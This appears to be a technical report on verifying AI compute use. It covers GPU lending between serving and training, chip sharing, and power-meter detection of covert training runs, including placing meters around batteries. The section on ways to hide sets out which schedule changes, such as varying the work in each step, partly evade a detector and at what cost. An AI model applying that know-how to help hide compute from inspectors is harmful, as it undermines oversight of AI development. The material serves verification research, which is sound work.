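Lending also depends on how fast the owner can get a chip back, because a large model can take minutes to load. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Ant Group that puts an idle model to sleep and keeps its weights in the server's main memory. For one large model, the chips become free in about a second, and the model wakes in about four seconds, compared with more than four minutes to start it from scratch.

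The Ant Group team replayed a week of requests to 1,100 serving GPUs. The operator could lend 38% of all GPU time and still respond fast enough for its customers if recovery took five seconds, but less than 8% if it took four minutes. The 38% is an upper limit because it assumes that borrowers always have work and that all the chips behind a service fall idle together. The models were also rarely used, so a busier service would have less GPU time to lend.

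Half of the idle periods lasted about a minute or less, but periods of more than an hour made up 59% of the idle time. Without lending, such a chip alternates between bursts of requests and long gaps. A borrower fills the gaps, which weakens both the contrast between idle and busy periods and the daily cycle.

Ant Group had about another 3,000 GPUs that received no valid requests. It kept models loaded on them for later tests, or in case it had to return to an older version. An inspector should therefore not assume that every chip in a serving fleet is handling user requests. If a group of chips has no users but draws a lot of power, the operator should be able to identify the workload that is borrowing them.

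### What does a mixed fleet's power look like?

Suppose 50,000 GPUs serve users, each drawing 600 watts when busy and 140 watts when idle, and traffic at the busiest hour is 2.6 times traffic at the quietest. If every chip is busy at the busiest hour, the fleet draws 30 MW. At the quietest hour, about 19,200 chips are busy and the fleet draws 15.8 MW.

Now the operator lends the other 30,800 chips to training, where each draws 532 watts, the average per chip in the 50,000-GPU training job. The draw at the quietest hour rises to 27.9 MW. The daily swing shrinks from 14.2 to 2.1 MW, and a meter on the building would record a nearly flat line.

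The effect on the iteration cadence depends on which jobs borrow the chips. If all the lent chips trained one model synchronously, their power draw would swing by about 17 MW at every training step. If each chip ran its own small job, their combined draw would typically fluctuate by only 0.1 MW. Both arrangements even out power draw over the day, but the single large job also produces a strong rhythm at night.

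In *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026) simulated such a fleet in much more detail. They combined records of 98,000 batch jobs at an MIT computing center with 44 million requests to Microsoft's language model services. They gave serving priority on the GPUs, ran batch jobs on the rest, and varied the share of serving while holding the number of GPUs and their utilization fixed.

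Total power varied less when serving and batch jobs were mixed than when either ran alone, so a graph of variability against the share of serving is U-shaped. This is because batch jobs, which arrive irregularly, can wait in a queue until serving leaves chips free. In a typical mixture, serving rose from midday into the evening while batch work declined, and the total was flatter across the day than either part.

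Changes in power draw over 15 minutes, by contrast, were largest at intermediate mixtures on busy systems, because users' requests affect the draw almost immediately and batch jobs only partly compensate. Jobs that rarely save their progress compensate even less, because in the simulation they could give up or take on chips only at a checkpoint. An inspector at a mixed site may therefore find almost no daily cycle in power draw but still see it change with users' demand over 15-minute periods.

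The simulation can't show the iteration cadence because it uses one-minute averages for batch jobs and a single average power for each active request, which removes anything that repeats once a second. The batch jobs came from an academic center with older chips, whose power the researchers scaled up to match the H100. The general mechanism seems sound to the extent that jobs can wait, but no published measurement from a real mixed site confirms the size of the effect.

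Serving software can also smooth the power draw of its chips. Long prompts used to occupy a chip for a whole scheduling step while other users waited. Most serving software now uses chunked prefill, which splits long prompts into pieces and processes them between the decode steps of other requests. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on one GPU. Under heavy load, small pieces cut the average rate of change in power by about 35%, while the share of time near maximum power rose from 44% to 60%. Peak power stayed about the same. Under light load, the rate of change fell by only 7%.

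So a heavily used serving chip can spend most of its time near full power even when no other job is using it. The measurements come from a consumer graphics card whose sensor updated about every half second, and the percentages for data center chips may well differ.

An operator can also deliberately change a mixed fleet's power draw. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes a trial in London with the company Emerald AI, in which software slowed the flexible jobs on 96 GPUs and kept the most important ones at full speed. In emergency tests, the cluster cut its draw by about 30% within 40 seconds. At a site with a contract to cut power on request, an evening drop may be a response to the grid operator rather than a fall in user demand. An inspector would need the grid operator's instructions to interpret the daily power curve.

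### Sharing one chip

So far each chip has run one job at a time. NVIDIA's data center chips also allow several programs to share a chip, in three ways:

| Method | How the programs share | What keeps them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | They take turns, and the chip switches between them | Software gives each its own memory addresses, without the hardware isolation of MIG |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | They run at the same time on the same circuits | Each has its own memory addresses, but a serious fault affects all of them |
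| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Each gets a fixed part of the chip | Hardware reserves processor cores, memory and cache for each part |

Descriptions of time-slicing differ slightly. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* says that it separates programs' addresses, performance and errors in software. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* emphasizes that it lacks MIG's hardware isolation of memory and faults. Microsoft recommends MIG for production work.

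NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* explains that an operator can use MPS to limit each program's share of the GPU's processing threads and memory. The thread limit caps a program's use but doesn't reserve any threads for it. If one program causes a fatal fault, every program on that GPU receives the error, and MPS accepts no new programs until all of them have exited. A company may accept this risk among its own jobs but not between jobs from different customers.

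Sharing a GPU slows the work running on it. In NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads*, a voice service handled about 1.00 request per second per GPU with MIG and 0.76 with time-slicing. The test did not include training, which would strain the shared chip much more than small speech models do.

All three methods weaken the assumption that a chip runs one job. A power meter on a shared chip records the jobs' combined power draw, even when MIG separates the jobs inside the chip. The chip's own records may not distinguish them either. NVIDIA's monitoring tools attribute everything that runs under MPS to a single MPS process. With time-slicing, NVIDIA's standard monitoring software for clusters can't assign its readings to individual containers, the packages that jobs run in. An inspector who reads "80% utilization" would not know how many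 jobs produced it.

### Training inside a serving system

These general methods are too coarse to follow users' demand, which changes within a second. Researchers have therefore built systems that schedule serving and training together. Most of them rely on Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. If *W* is a table of *d* × *k* parameters in the original model, LoRA uses

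*W* + *BA*,

where *B* has *d* × *r* parameters, *A* has *r* × *k*, and *r* is small. For *d* = *k* = 8,192 and *r* = 16, the addition has 262,144 parameters, or 0.4% of the original 67 million.

Serving and LoRA fine-tuning can share one copy of the large model, so running both takes little more memory for parameters than running one. Much of their computation is also similar, because the forward pass processes a training example much as prefill processes a prompt. The main difference is that fine-tuning has to keep intermediate results for the backward pass.

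*DeltaServe* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses this similarity to put training examples into the same batches as users' prompts. The scheduler predicts how long each batch will take before running it, and adds only as many training examples as users' response times allow. The backward pass runs in a separate process under MPS. After each layer of the model, that process checks whether serving needs the chip and yields the chip if so.

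DeltaServe was tested with records from the software company Nutanix, whose coding assistant used about 60% of its capacity on average. It met every response-time target and fine-tuned 2.9 times as fast as LLMStation, an earlier system that met only 85% of the targets. It also fine-tuned about 40% faster than a setup with the same amount of hardware that reserved one GPU for fine-tuning.

Running both jobs on the same chip removes more of what an inspector might look for than lending whole chips does. The chip has fewer idle moments, and users' requests set the pace of the training. A fine-tuning step may finish quickly when there are few requests and slowly when there are many, so the timing of the steps should be irregular, although Chen and colleagues published no power measurements that would confirm this.

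ROSE, a system from a Hong Kong university and Alibaba, uses chips that are serving users to run reinforcement learning rollouts, in which the model in training attempts tasks. These tasks are often long, with many steps, and rollouts took more than 70% of the training time in the team's measurements. ROSE keeps both the public model and the model in training on each serving chip. When users' requests surge, it takes memory and computing time away from the rollouts, which can tolerate delays of a few seconds.

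Gao and colleagues tested this with 16 to 48 training GPUs and 16 to 64 serving GPUs. Training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems limited to their own GPUs, and users' response times stayed within their targets. Part of that gain comes from having more chips. ROSE finished the rollouts 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as systems that rent extra GPUs on demand.

Keeping two large models on a chip uses a lot of memory. Shi and colleagues calculate that a borrowing model of 373 gigabytes, spread over eight 141-gigabyte chips, would take up a third of each chip's memory. That memory would be unavailable for users' requests, so ModelLess gives the whole chip to one model at a time.

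The reverse, filling the pauses of a training run with another job, is much harder. Choukse and colleagues thought that saving and restoring a second job's state at every gap would slow the training. In ModelLess, waking takes four seconds, more than ten times as long as a 0.3-second pause between training steps. So the second job would have to stay on the chip the whole time, and a large model in training probably leaves little room for it. Longer waits are more promising, such as those of the reinforcement learning chips that spend about 75% of their time waiting for new answers.

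### Could a frontier run live on borrowed chips?

The jobs that borrow chips today are mostly small. In Alibaba's records for April to June 2024, 67% of spot jobs asked for one GPU and 14% asked for eight per server. A frontier pretraining run needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, and three features of lending make such a run difficult on borrowed chips.

Interruptions are the most obvious problem. In the Ant Group data, if the operator lends a card after one minute without requests, its owner takes it back about 99 times a day. A synchronous job that used ten groups of cards with unrelated owners would lose one of them about every minute and a half. If the operator instead waited for half an hour without requests, owners would take back a card only about three times a day, and cards would still be free 27% of the time, before allowing for response-time targets. That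 suits a fine-tuning job on one server, but a job on a thousand servers would still never have all of them for long.

Each interruption also wastes more GPU time as the job grows. By the formula in Alibaba's scheduler, stopping a job ten minutes after its last checkpoint wastes ten GPU-minutes if the job uses one GPU, and more than 8,300 GPU-hours if it uses 50,000.

Finally, fewer chips are spare when serving demand is high. A 50,000-GPU serving fleet with a 10% safety margin and a 2.6-to-1 daily cycle has about 32,500 spare chips at the quietest hour but only 4,500 at the busiest, and those 4,500 are the reserve for unexpected demand. A training run that needs a constant number of chips could therefore rely on few of the spare chips. Aryl lets some jobs change how many chips they use, but only within a limited range and only if they train well when the number changes.

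Loosely connected training could weaken this conclusion. If a run is split across groups of chips that do not wait for each other, it can lose a group and continue, so an operator could in principle add groups at night and remove them in the morning. For a large model, each group would still need thousands of chips at once. Nobody has published an account of a frontier training run on capacity borrowed from serving.

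A large training run does not have to borrow its chips, however. Alibaba puts both large language model training and online serving in its high-priority class, and neither has to give way to the other. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a developer built two language models, reports a single in-house scheduler for training and inference, with jobs of up to about 10,000 accelerators. When an important job needs room, the scheduler stops the jobs whose removal displaces the least work. In such a pool, a large training run can hold its chips for weeks while serving and small jobs come and go. The building's daily power cycle would then be weaker but still visible, and the run's power draw would keep its full rhythm unless the operator smoothed it.

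### What does "serving only" mean?

If an operator declares that a building only serves users, an inspector needs to know which of these practices count as serving. DeepSeek's servers would fit the declaration during the day but not at night. A building running DeltaServe would serve users around the clock while training small additions to its model. A rule against any change to a model's parameters would forbid this ordinary commercial practice, but a rule against only pretraining would allow it.

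Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because a building can generate answers for a training run without calculating any gradients. In ROSE, the serving chips generate the rollouts that the run's own chips lack the capacity for. The serving site also receives a new version of the model after each training step. More than 95% of the parameters stay the same between versions, so ROSE sends only the differences, which takes less than 20 seconds even over a 20-gigabit link between data centers.

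The site's owner may not be the one training the model. Ant Group's platform sells rollout capacity as a product alongside ordinary online and batch serving, although Shi and colleagues have not yet tested that part of ModelLess from end to end. A cloud company could accurately say that all its chips run inference while a customer used those chips for rollouts to train a model.

A declaration would be easier to check if it described jobs instead of buildings. It would list how many chips each job uses, for how long, and whether the job changes a model's parameters or supplies data to another job that does. Schedulers already need much of this information to choose which jobs to run or stop. But users of Alibaba's cluster submitted about 655,000 jobs in October 2024, or 21,000 a day, so an inspector could examine only a sample or the largest ones. The cluster's priority labels would not narrow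 the search, because they put large training runs in the same class as online serving.

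## Can a meter on the building still find training?

In simulation, a meter on the building can still detect training, provided that no battery or capacitor smooths the power draw before it reaches the meter. Kimpson and colleagues published the most direct test in October 2026. They compared a building that serves users, as its operator declares, with one where a large synchronous training run has secretly replaced serving. They measured how often a single power meter could tell the two apart, including when the operator changes the training schedule to avoid detection.

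### The simulated building

Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real facility, so they generated their own. The training half comes from a model that Ko and Zhu built to study grid oscillations in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. In this model, step *i* of a run lasts

*Tᵢ* = 1 / (*f*₀(1 + *ξᵢ*)),

where *f*₀ is the run's cadence, somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, and *ξᵢ* is a random variation of about 10%. The chips spend 55% to 80% of each step at high power. Their draw then falls by an average of 30% while they exchange results. Both levels also vary by about 5% of peak power from one step to the next. Fine-tuning jobs have a slower cadence and a deeper drop.

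Ko and Zhu took most of these values from published measurements. The 30% drop is modest, since *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of loads that swing between 10% and 100% of their rating. For the mix of jobs, Ko and Zhu used what they call an educated estimate, giving 90% of the AI load to one dominant run and splitting the rest between small training runs and fine-tuning. Researchers at Amazon's cloud business and Meta said the resulting power traces matched their experience, but Ko and Zhu had no facility data for a numerical comparison.

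In the original model, a run's step times vary around a fixed average, so its cadence never shifts for long. But in real runs, an overheating GPU or a congested network link can cut throughput by tens of percent for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours, and every other chip has to wait. Kimpson and colleagues therefore let the dominant run's cadence drift slowly away from its average and back.

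They also had to write the serving half themselves, because Ko and Zhu expected serving to run in smaller, separate facilities and left it out. Their serving load has a constant base with three kinds of fluctuation on top:

- random noise between 0.1 and 4 Hz, which stands for decode
- a slow rise and fall in the strength of that noise, because requests load the parts of a mixture-of-experts model unevenly
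- brief pulses at random moments, which stand for prefill

None of these has a regular rhythm. In both versions of the building, the dominant workload shares the meter with four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs. The detector therefore has to find a large rhythm among several small ones that are also present when there is no large training run.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

The obvious test is to plot the frequency spectrum of five minutes of power readings and look for a tall peak. This detected 98% of training runs with a steady cadence. It detected 59% when the cadence varied by about 0.1 Hz and only 23% at 0.4 Hz, because the peak spreads across many frequencies and no longer stands out from the background.

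Kimpson and colleagues used a tracker from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy instead, two fields in which researchers also look for faint tones that change pitch. It works in three stages:

1. It cuts the five-minute record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates the spectrum of each. Together these form a spectrogram, a map of signal power by time and frequency. The search covers 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, in 23 bins of 0.0625 Hz each.
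2. It compares each bin with the median bin of the same frame. If *S* is the signal power in a bin and *M* is the frame's median, the contrast is *L* = ln(*S*/*M*).
3. It looks for the path across the map, with one bin per frame, that collects the most contrast while moving as little as possible.

The score of a record is that of its best path:

*V* = (1/*n*) × max [ Σ *L*(*kⱼ*, *j*) − *λ* Σ |*kⱼ* − *kⱼ*₋₁| ].

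Here *n* is the number of frames, *kⱼ* is the bin that the path occupies in frame *j*, and *λ* is the penalty for moving by one bin, which they set to 1. The score is the average contrast along the path minus a penalty for every change of frequency.

A training rhythm with ten times the median power in every frame would score ln 10, or about 2.3, if it stayed at one frequency. If it moved by one bin in every second frame, its score would drop by about half a point, to 1.8. Serving noise has bright bins too, but they appear at scattered frequencies, so a path that follows them incurs large penalties for its jumps. One serving record scored 0.73. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold at about 0.91, the score that only 1% of simulated serving records exceed.

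With this threshold, the tracker detected every undisguised run when the cadence wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% when it wandered by 1.5 Hz. The latter is close to a worst case, since that much wander is as large as the fastest cadence in the model. For comparison, a near-ideal test given the average spectrum of both kinds of building detected every run at every level of wander. An inspector could not use that test, because nobody knows those spectra for a real building in advance.

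### How good must the meter be?

The main tests used 20 readings a second, but the tracker still caught nearly every run at two readings a second. It caught 33% of runs at one reading a second, and did no better than chance at one every two seconds.

A meter that takes two readings a second shows any cadence above 1 Hz at a false, lower frequency. A 1.3 Hz cadence, for example, appears at 0.7 Hz. Half of the simulated runs have cadences above 1 Hz, and the tracker still finds them. Many commercial meters, however, filter out fast signals to prevent these false readings. A meter with such a filter would need to take at least 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search band.

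Each reading must also average over a short enough time. The tracker caught 94% of runs when the meter averaged over half a second and only 32% when it averaged over a full second, even with 20 readings a second. This rules out Meta's routine rack records, which average over one second. Ardestani and colleagues explain that the metering chip in each rack's power supply passes on a reading every 100 milliseconds, so the limitation comes from later processing, not the sensor. An inspector would still want a meter that the operator does not control.

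The third requirement is that the equipment between the chips and the meter let enough of the power swing through. When it suppressed half of the swing in a band of frequencies around the cadence, detection fell by at most two percentage points. When it removed 90% or more near the middle of the search range, the tracker detected only 45% to 63% of runs.

Ordinary meters can meet these conditions. The fast recorders that some grid operators already require at the point of connection would qualify, but they sit on the grid side of any battery, so they would measure the building's power draw after the battery has smoothed it.

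### Eight ways to hide

Kimpson and colleagues then assumed an operator who knows the detector, its threshold and the type of meter. They tried eight changes to the training schedule at a range of strengths, 46 settings in all. They also measured how much four of the changes slowed training on a single A100 GPU.

| Change to the training run | Most windows hidden from the tracker | Measured price |
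|---|---|---|
| Irregular idle time between steps | 24% | 159% more time for the same amount of training data |
| A cadence that drifts on purpose | 3% | 356% more time at one strong setting |
| Steps that start slightly early or late | None | Not measured |
| Varied amounts of work per step | 55% or 73%, in two versions | No lost time, but 267% or 93% more compute for the same result |
| A different cadence within the search band | None | Not measured |
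| Gentler rises and falls in power | None | Not measured |
| Filler work in the pauses | None | An upper bound only |
| Other training jobs on the same meter | None | Not measured |

The tracker caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 settings. The simpler tests missed a large share of windows under seven of the eight changes. Varied work made them miss 88% without slowing the training, so an inspector who only looked for a fixed peak would be easy to fool.

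Adding idle time was a poor way to hide training. The most effective version made training take more than two and a half times as long, and a version that slowed training even more hid fewer windows.

Varied work is different because the chips never wait. Some steps process much more data than others, so the pauses come at irregular intervals. Only extreme variation defeated the tracker, and the operator pays for that in how well the model learns. The team explains this with a standard formula, in which an update based on *B* samples makes a fraction

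*B* / (*B* + *B*ₙ)

of the progress that an update based on unlimited data would make. *B*ₙ, the gradient noise scale, measures how much the gradients differ between samples. If *B* equals *B*ₙ, the fraction is a half. Eight times as much data raises it to eight ninths, which is less than twice the progress. An operator that puts a lot of data into a few very large steps therefore wastes much of it.

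To measure the waste, the team trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens of web text. With the version that hid 73% of windows, the model was no better than one trained on an honest schedule with about 207 million tokens, so the operator would need 93% more compute. With the other version, honest training needed only about 109 million tokens to match the result, so the operator would need 267% more compute. Tuning the learning rate and other settings for both the hidden and the honest training reduced the 93% to 81%.

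Even 81% is about four times the slowdown that Scher and Thiergart thought a state could easily tolerate. But that figure may not apply to large models. If an honest run's steps are small compared with *B*ₙ, larger steps still use data efficiently, and the formula predicts a much smaller slowdown. It also predicts a slowdown of only about 25% for the version that had a 93% slowdown in the experiment. The formula assumes the best learning rate for every step, which the experiment did not achieve. One attempt to adjust the learning rate to the size of each step increased the slowdown to 116%, so it is unclear whether a skilled operator could get much closer to 25%.

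The detector could improve too. The tracker scores only the best path, while a related method adds up the evidence from all paths. On the harder-to-catch version of varied work, the related method caught 36% of windows, compared with 28% for the tracker.

Real hardware may also offer a clue that the simulation lacks. Developers usually split a large step into smaller batches of fixed size, called micro-steps, and varying the work in each step changes the number of micro-steps. *LLM-PowerTrace* reports measurements from four GPUs in which each micro-step has its own power pattern, with a short peak in the forward pass and a longer, more variable backward pass. Varying the number of micro-steps would leave that faster rhythm intact. An inspector would probably need a faster meter, closer to the chips, to use it.

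### What changes over a day?

A training run lasts for weeks, so an inspector gets many chances to detect it. But checking more time windows also produces more false alarms. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so at a 1% false-alarm rate per window, a building where no training is happening would trigger about three alarms every day.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into one running total. For each window they calculate *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated serving windows that score at least as high, and multiply the total by 1/(2√*p*). They raise the alarm when the total passes 1,000. If the building is only serving models, the multiplier averages 1, so the chance of a false alarm is at most one in a thousand, however long the inspector watches. An ordinary window with *p* = 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.71. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 serving windows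 multiplies it by 35, so two in a row are enough to raise the alarm, and an undisguised training run could do this within ten minutes.

This test flagged all 200 simulated runs of the first version of varied work within six hours. Of the 200 simulated runs of the second version, it flagged 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Among 2,000 buildings with no training, it raised three false alarms in a day.

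This test would never catch most of the remaining 13%. The 73% hiding rate is an average over runs that differ greatly. The tracker catches most windows of some runs, but in others it flags windows at close to the rate for a building with no training. If it caught about a quarter of the windows in every run, it would flag every run quickly. How hard a run is to catch depends strongly on its cadence.

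The 87% is therefore too optimistic against a well-informed operator. The simulation picks each run's cadence at random, but an operator who knows the detector could test a schedule against it first. If all the surviving runs use the cadences where the tracker does worst, about a third of the runs at those cadences would survive the day. The operator would still bear the full loss in learning.

The guarantee on false alarms could also fail in a real building, because it assumes that a false alarm in one window does not make one in the next more likely. A fan or a regular bulk job could produce the same misleading rhythm for weeks.

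### Do filler work and batteries defeat it?

In simulation, filling the pauses did not hide any training from the tracker. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's filler kernel removed the training pulses completely. Both results could be right, although they seem to conflict.

Meta's engineers wanted to shrink the swings, and they judged the result from a chart of the cluster's power. The tracker measures how far a rhythm stands above everything else in the same frame, whatever its absolute size, so a swing reduced to a small fraction of its former height can still score well if the rest of the record is quiet. When meter noise is the only interference, five minutes of readings can reveal a steady ripple that is smaller than the error in any single reading and too small to see on a chart.

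The simulated record has very little noise once training takes over, because serving, the noisiest workload in the model, has stopped and the meter's random error is only about 0.5% of its average reading. The simulated filler is also simple. According to the study's appendix, it raises the power in each pause part or all of the way to the level of the computing phase, but does not change the timing of the steps or the 5% variation in power from one step to the next. So even a run with completely filled pauses would not draw constant power in this model, and the remaining changes would still come at the boundaries between steps. Real chips that run against a power limit may vary less.

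The simulation is therefore a better guide to a power floor, which leaves a clear rhythm in the power draw, than to a filler that holds the chips at a constant draw. It suggests that a 90% floor would not hide a training run if little else in the building varied at the same frequencies, even though the floor would cut the 50,000-GPU job's swing from 28 to 3.5 MW.

Kimpson and colleagues say they do not model a battery large enough to flatten the load, but they do have some evidence on partial smoothing. In the search band, the training run's random background is about 1,000 times as strong as the meter noise in power, or about 30 times in amplitude. A battery that reduced all fluctuations equally would have to reduce them about thirtyfold to bring that background down to the level of the meter noise, and the training peak would still be above that level.

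The Stanford team's rack battery would shrink a once-a-second swing about fiftyfold, which is past that point. It also reduces fast fluctuations more than slow ones, so slow noise would score too high in the tracker unless the inspector corrected for it. The study measures how much such a filter weakens the signal but not how it affects the detection rate. Cooling equipment outside the battery could also hide the ripple. Kimpson and colleagues suggest metering the chips' side of the battery, or the battery itself.

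### Serving and training on the same meter

The simulated operator replaces all of its main serving work with training. Many real operators would keep serving users on some of their chips, and the main tests do not cover this. The concealment strategy that adds other work to the building adds only more training and fine-tuning. An appendix tests a training run that makes up half of the load alongside unrelated work, and three detection rules detected it every time.

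Whether serving could hide a training run in a larger building depends on how the fluctuations in serving power add up. The simulation treats all serving as one system whose power fluctuates by about 40% of its peak. If 1,000 copies of a model fluctuated independently, their total would vary by only 40%/√1,000, or 1.3%. A synchronous run's power would still drop by 30% at every step, so a run on a small part of a large site could stand out.

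The copies are only assumed to be independent, though. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026), a study of how data centers could support grid voltage, made the same assumption when it built a simulated site from GPU measurements and started each copy at a random time. If a shared scheduler sent requests to all copies in waves, their combined fluctuations would grow much faster with the number of copies.

### Are real training steps fast enough?

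The tracker searches for rhythms that repeat every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but large runs can be slower. Chaudhary and colleagues work with steps of one to ten seconds, and Krajacic and colleagues cite reports of swings at frequencies as low as 0.05 Hz, or one every 20 seconds.

Kimpson and colleagues leave asynchronous training and cadences outside the search band out of their study. They argue that an operator who deliberately slows the cadence needs larger steps, which eventually impair learning. But a developer of a very large model may use long steps for reasons unrelated to avoiding detection, and the search would then miss the training run.

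An inspector can address this by searching lower frequencies. That requires longer frames, because a rhythm with a ten-second cycle completes fewer than two cycles in 16 seconds, too few to measure its frequency well. Longer frames are easy to collect from a run that lasts for weeks, but if the rhythm drifts, its signal would spread across more frequencies within each frame. The team has not tested how well the tracker would work at these lower frequencies.

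### What else sets off the alarm?

A high score means that the building's power has a steady or slowly changing rhythm. It does not identify the cause. To see whether a more elaborate detector could do better, Kimpson and colleagues tested three others. Two of them combine seven or eight features of each power record, including the tracker's score, and the third is a machine-learning classifier that examines the shape of the power trace. All three separated simulated training from simulated serving perfectly. They then scored five loads that train nothing:

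- a program that does all the work of a training step and discards the result
- a program that calculates gradients but never updates the model
- a non-AI program with a similar cycle
- a power controller that oscillates
- a serving system whose requests arrive in regular waves

Every detector flagged all five at least 97% of the time. No analysis of power can separate the first from training, because both produce the same power record. A cheater has little reason to run it, but the other four could occur in a building with an honest operator.

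Bulk serving is the most likely cause. *LLM-PowerTrace* includes measurements of GPUs that always have the same number of requests in progress, as they would when working through a large backlog. The requests start together and finish at about the same time, and then the next group starts, so the power draw repeats with each group. In 22 combinations of model and hardware, the cycle lasted from 2.5 to 26 seconds. Four of these cycles fall inside the tracker's search band. In eight more, a weaker rhythm at twice the basic rate would fall inside it. Short prompts with short answers took about 1.7 seconds, near the middle of the band.

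Those tests make serving look more regular than it usually is, because every answer had the same length. People ask for answers of different lengths, so their requests soon stop running in sync. A company that uses a model to grade or classify millions of documents may come much closer to the test conditions.

Prefill pools are a more speculative case. Some operators process prompts on one group of servers, the prefill pool, and generate answers on another. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a prefill pool that is always busy repeats similar forward passes and data transfers, and may develop a cycle like that of training. In the closest measurements, from *LLM-PowerTrace*, however, long prompts held a GPU within a few percent of its power limit, and these tests were among the least rhythmic of the serving tests. But the same GPU also generated the answers, so a dedicated pool could behave differently.

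The chips' own power controllers can also make power draw oscillate. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. They expect it to matter less in a large building, because the oscillations from independent controllers partly cancel out. Across 50,000 chips, the combined oscillation would shrink more than two-hundredfold relative to that of synchronous training.

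That helps an inspector find training but does less to prevent false alarms. In a building that really is only serving models, the background noise partly cancels in the same way, so the controllers' rhythm would stand out about as clearly as it does on one chip. The same goes for thousands of servers that work through identical backlogs at the same pace, even if they started at different times.

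One remedy is to list each building's harmless rhythms, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments. The inspector would need access to the hardware to compile the list. An operator that knew the list could try to hide a training run behind a listed rhythm, so the inspector should check whether any of these rhythms has grown stronger or changed shape instead of ignoring them.

A site may also be allowed to fine-tune models or train small ones. The tracker would find the rhythms of those jobs too, but their frequency does not show how large each job is. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026), by the same researchers, addresses the separate question of how much computation is consistent with a power record.

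### The missing measurements

Every detection rate above comes from simulated power. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat the work on real training across many GPUs with an external meter, but they do not yet have the equipment. A single GPU is a poor substitute because it never pauses to exchange data with other GPUs. Their A100 drew about 370 watts, and the training rhythm changed that by only a few watts.

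The shortage of measured data affects the whole field. Krajacic and colleagues note that researchers have often used simple square waves in place of real data center loads. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models the power draw of whole serving sites from measurements of a limited number of servers. *LLM-PowerTrace* has thousands of GPU measurements, but none from a training job that spans several servers or from a facility's meter, and the paper lists both as future work.

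Records from honest serving buildings may be the most urgent need. The training model is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues chose the strength of the serving fluctuations and have not checked it against real traces. The alarm threshold depends entirely on that serving model. If real serving is more rhythmic, the same threshold would cause false alarms for honest operators more than 1% of the time, and raising it would let more hidden training runs go undetected. An inspector could instead set the threshold from the building's own records, as long as no training took place while the meter was recording.

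## Where must the meter sit when a battery stands in between?

An inspector can measure the full power swings behind any battery or capacitor by placing the meter between it and the chips. The closer the meters are to the chips, the more of them the inspector needs, and the more access to the operator's equipment. If the storage is a battery at the edge of the site, the inspector can instead keep the outer meter and put a second one on the battery.

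### Seven metering points

Meta's 150 MW site is a realistic basis for counting meters. It has 60 main switchboards in the layout that Ardestani and colleagues describe. A 100 MW site with the same layout would have 40 main switchboards, about 1,540 GPU racks and about 55,000 GPUs. It would also have about 500 panels if each carried its full 197.5 kW.

| Metering point | Smoothing that has already acted | Smoothing that cannot affect the reading | Meters at 100 MW | Access needed |
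|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility connection | All storage on the site, filler work | Batteries on the utility's side | One or a few | Substation |
| Site battery terminals | Storage in the racks, filler work | Batteries on the utility's side | One or a few | Battery yard |
| Main switchboard | Storage in or beside the racks, filler work | Site battery | 40 | Electrical rooms |
| Row panel | Storage in or beside the racks, filler work | Site battery, storage at the switchboard | About 500 | Data halls |
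| Rack input | Storage inside the rack, filler work | Site battery, batteries between row and rack | About 1,540 | Every rack |
| Rack's internal supply | Capacitors on the server boards, filler work | Power-shelf capacitors and all storage further out | 1,540 or more | Inside every rack |
| Chip's supply cable | Capacitors on the card, filler work | All other storage | About 55,000 | Inside every server |

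If a site has a battery, the switchboards are the best-value place for meters. *EasyRider* lists as a drawback of site batteries that the power swings still run through the building's internal wiring, but this means an inspector can measure the swings there. Each of Meta's switchboards feeds about 1,380 GPUs. If each GPU's draw swings by 560 watts, as in the 50,000-GPU job, the load on a 3 MW switchboard swings by about 0.8 MW. An inspector should meter every switchboard, even though metering only some would save money, because the operator could put the hidden run on the unmetered ones.

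Baker and colleagues note that metering every chip precisely might require a redesigned server, with a small device between each chip and its power supply. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply conductors of a single H200 card, which did not require changing the server's design. They expect a regulator would still need physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

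### A meter on the battery itself

A battery that flattens the load has to charge when the chips pause and discharge when they compute. As Kimpson and colleagues point out, its own power flow therefore repeats at the training cadence. If *L* is the load, *G* the draw from the grid and *B* the power that the battery supplies (negative while it charges), then at every moment

*L* = *G* + *B*.

The load's swing at the cadence cannot exceed the sum of the swings of *G* and *B*, so at least one of the two meters must record at least half of it, however the operator programs the battery. In simulation, losing half of the swing around the cadence lowered the tracker's detection rate by at most two percentage points.

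The worst case for the inspector is a mediocre battery that cancels about half of the swing. A better battery removes more of the rhythm from the grid meter's readings but adds more of it to those of the battery's own meter. The control equation in *EasyRider* implies that the battery's current carries over 99.9% of a swing that repeats every second and 93% of one that repeats every 24 seconds.

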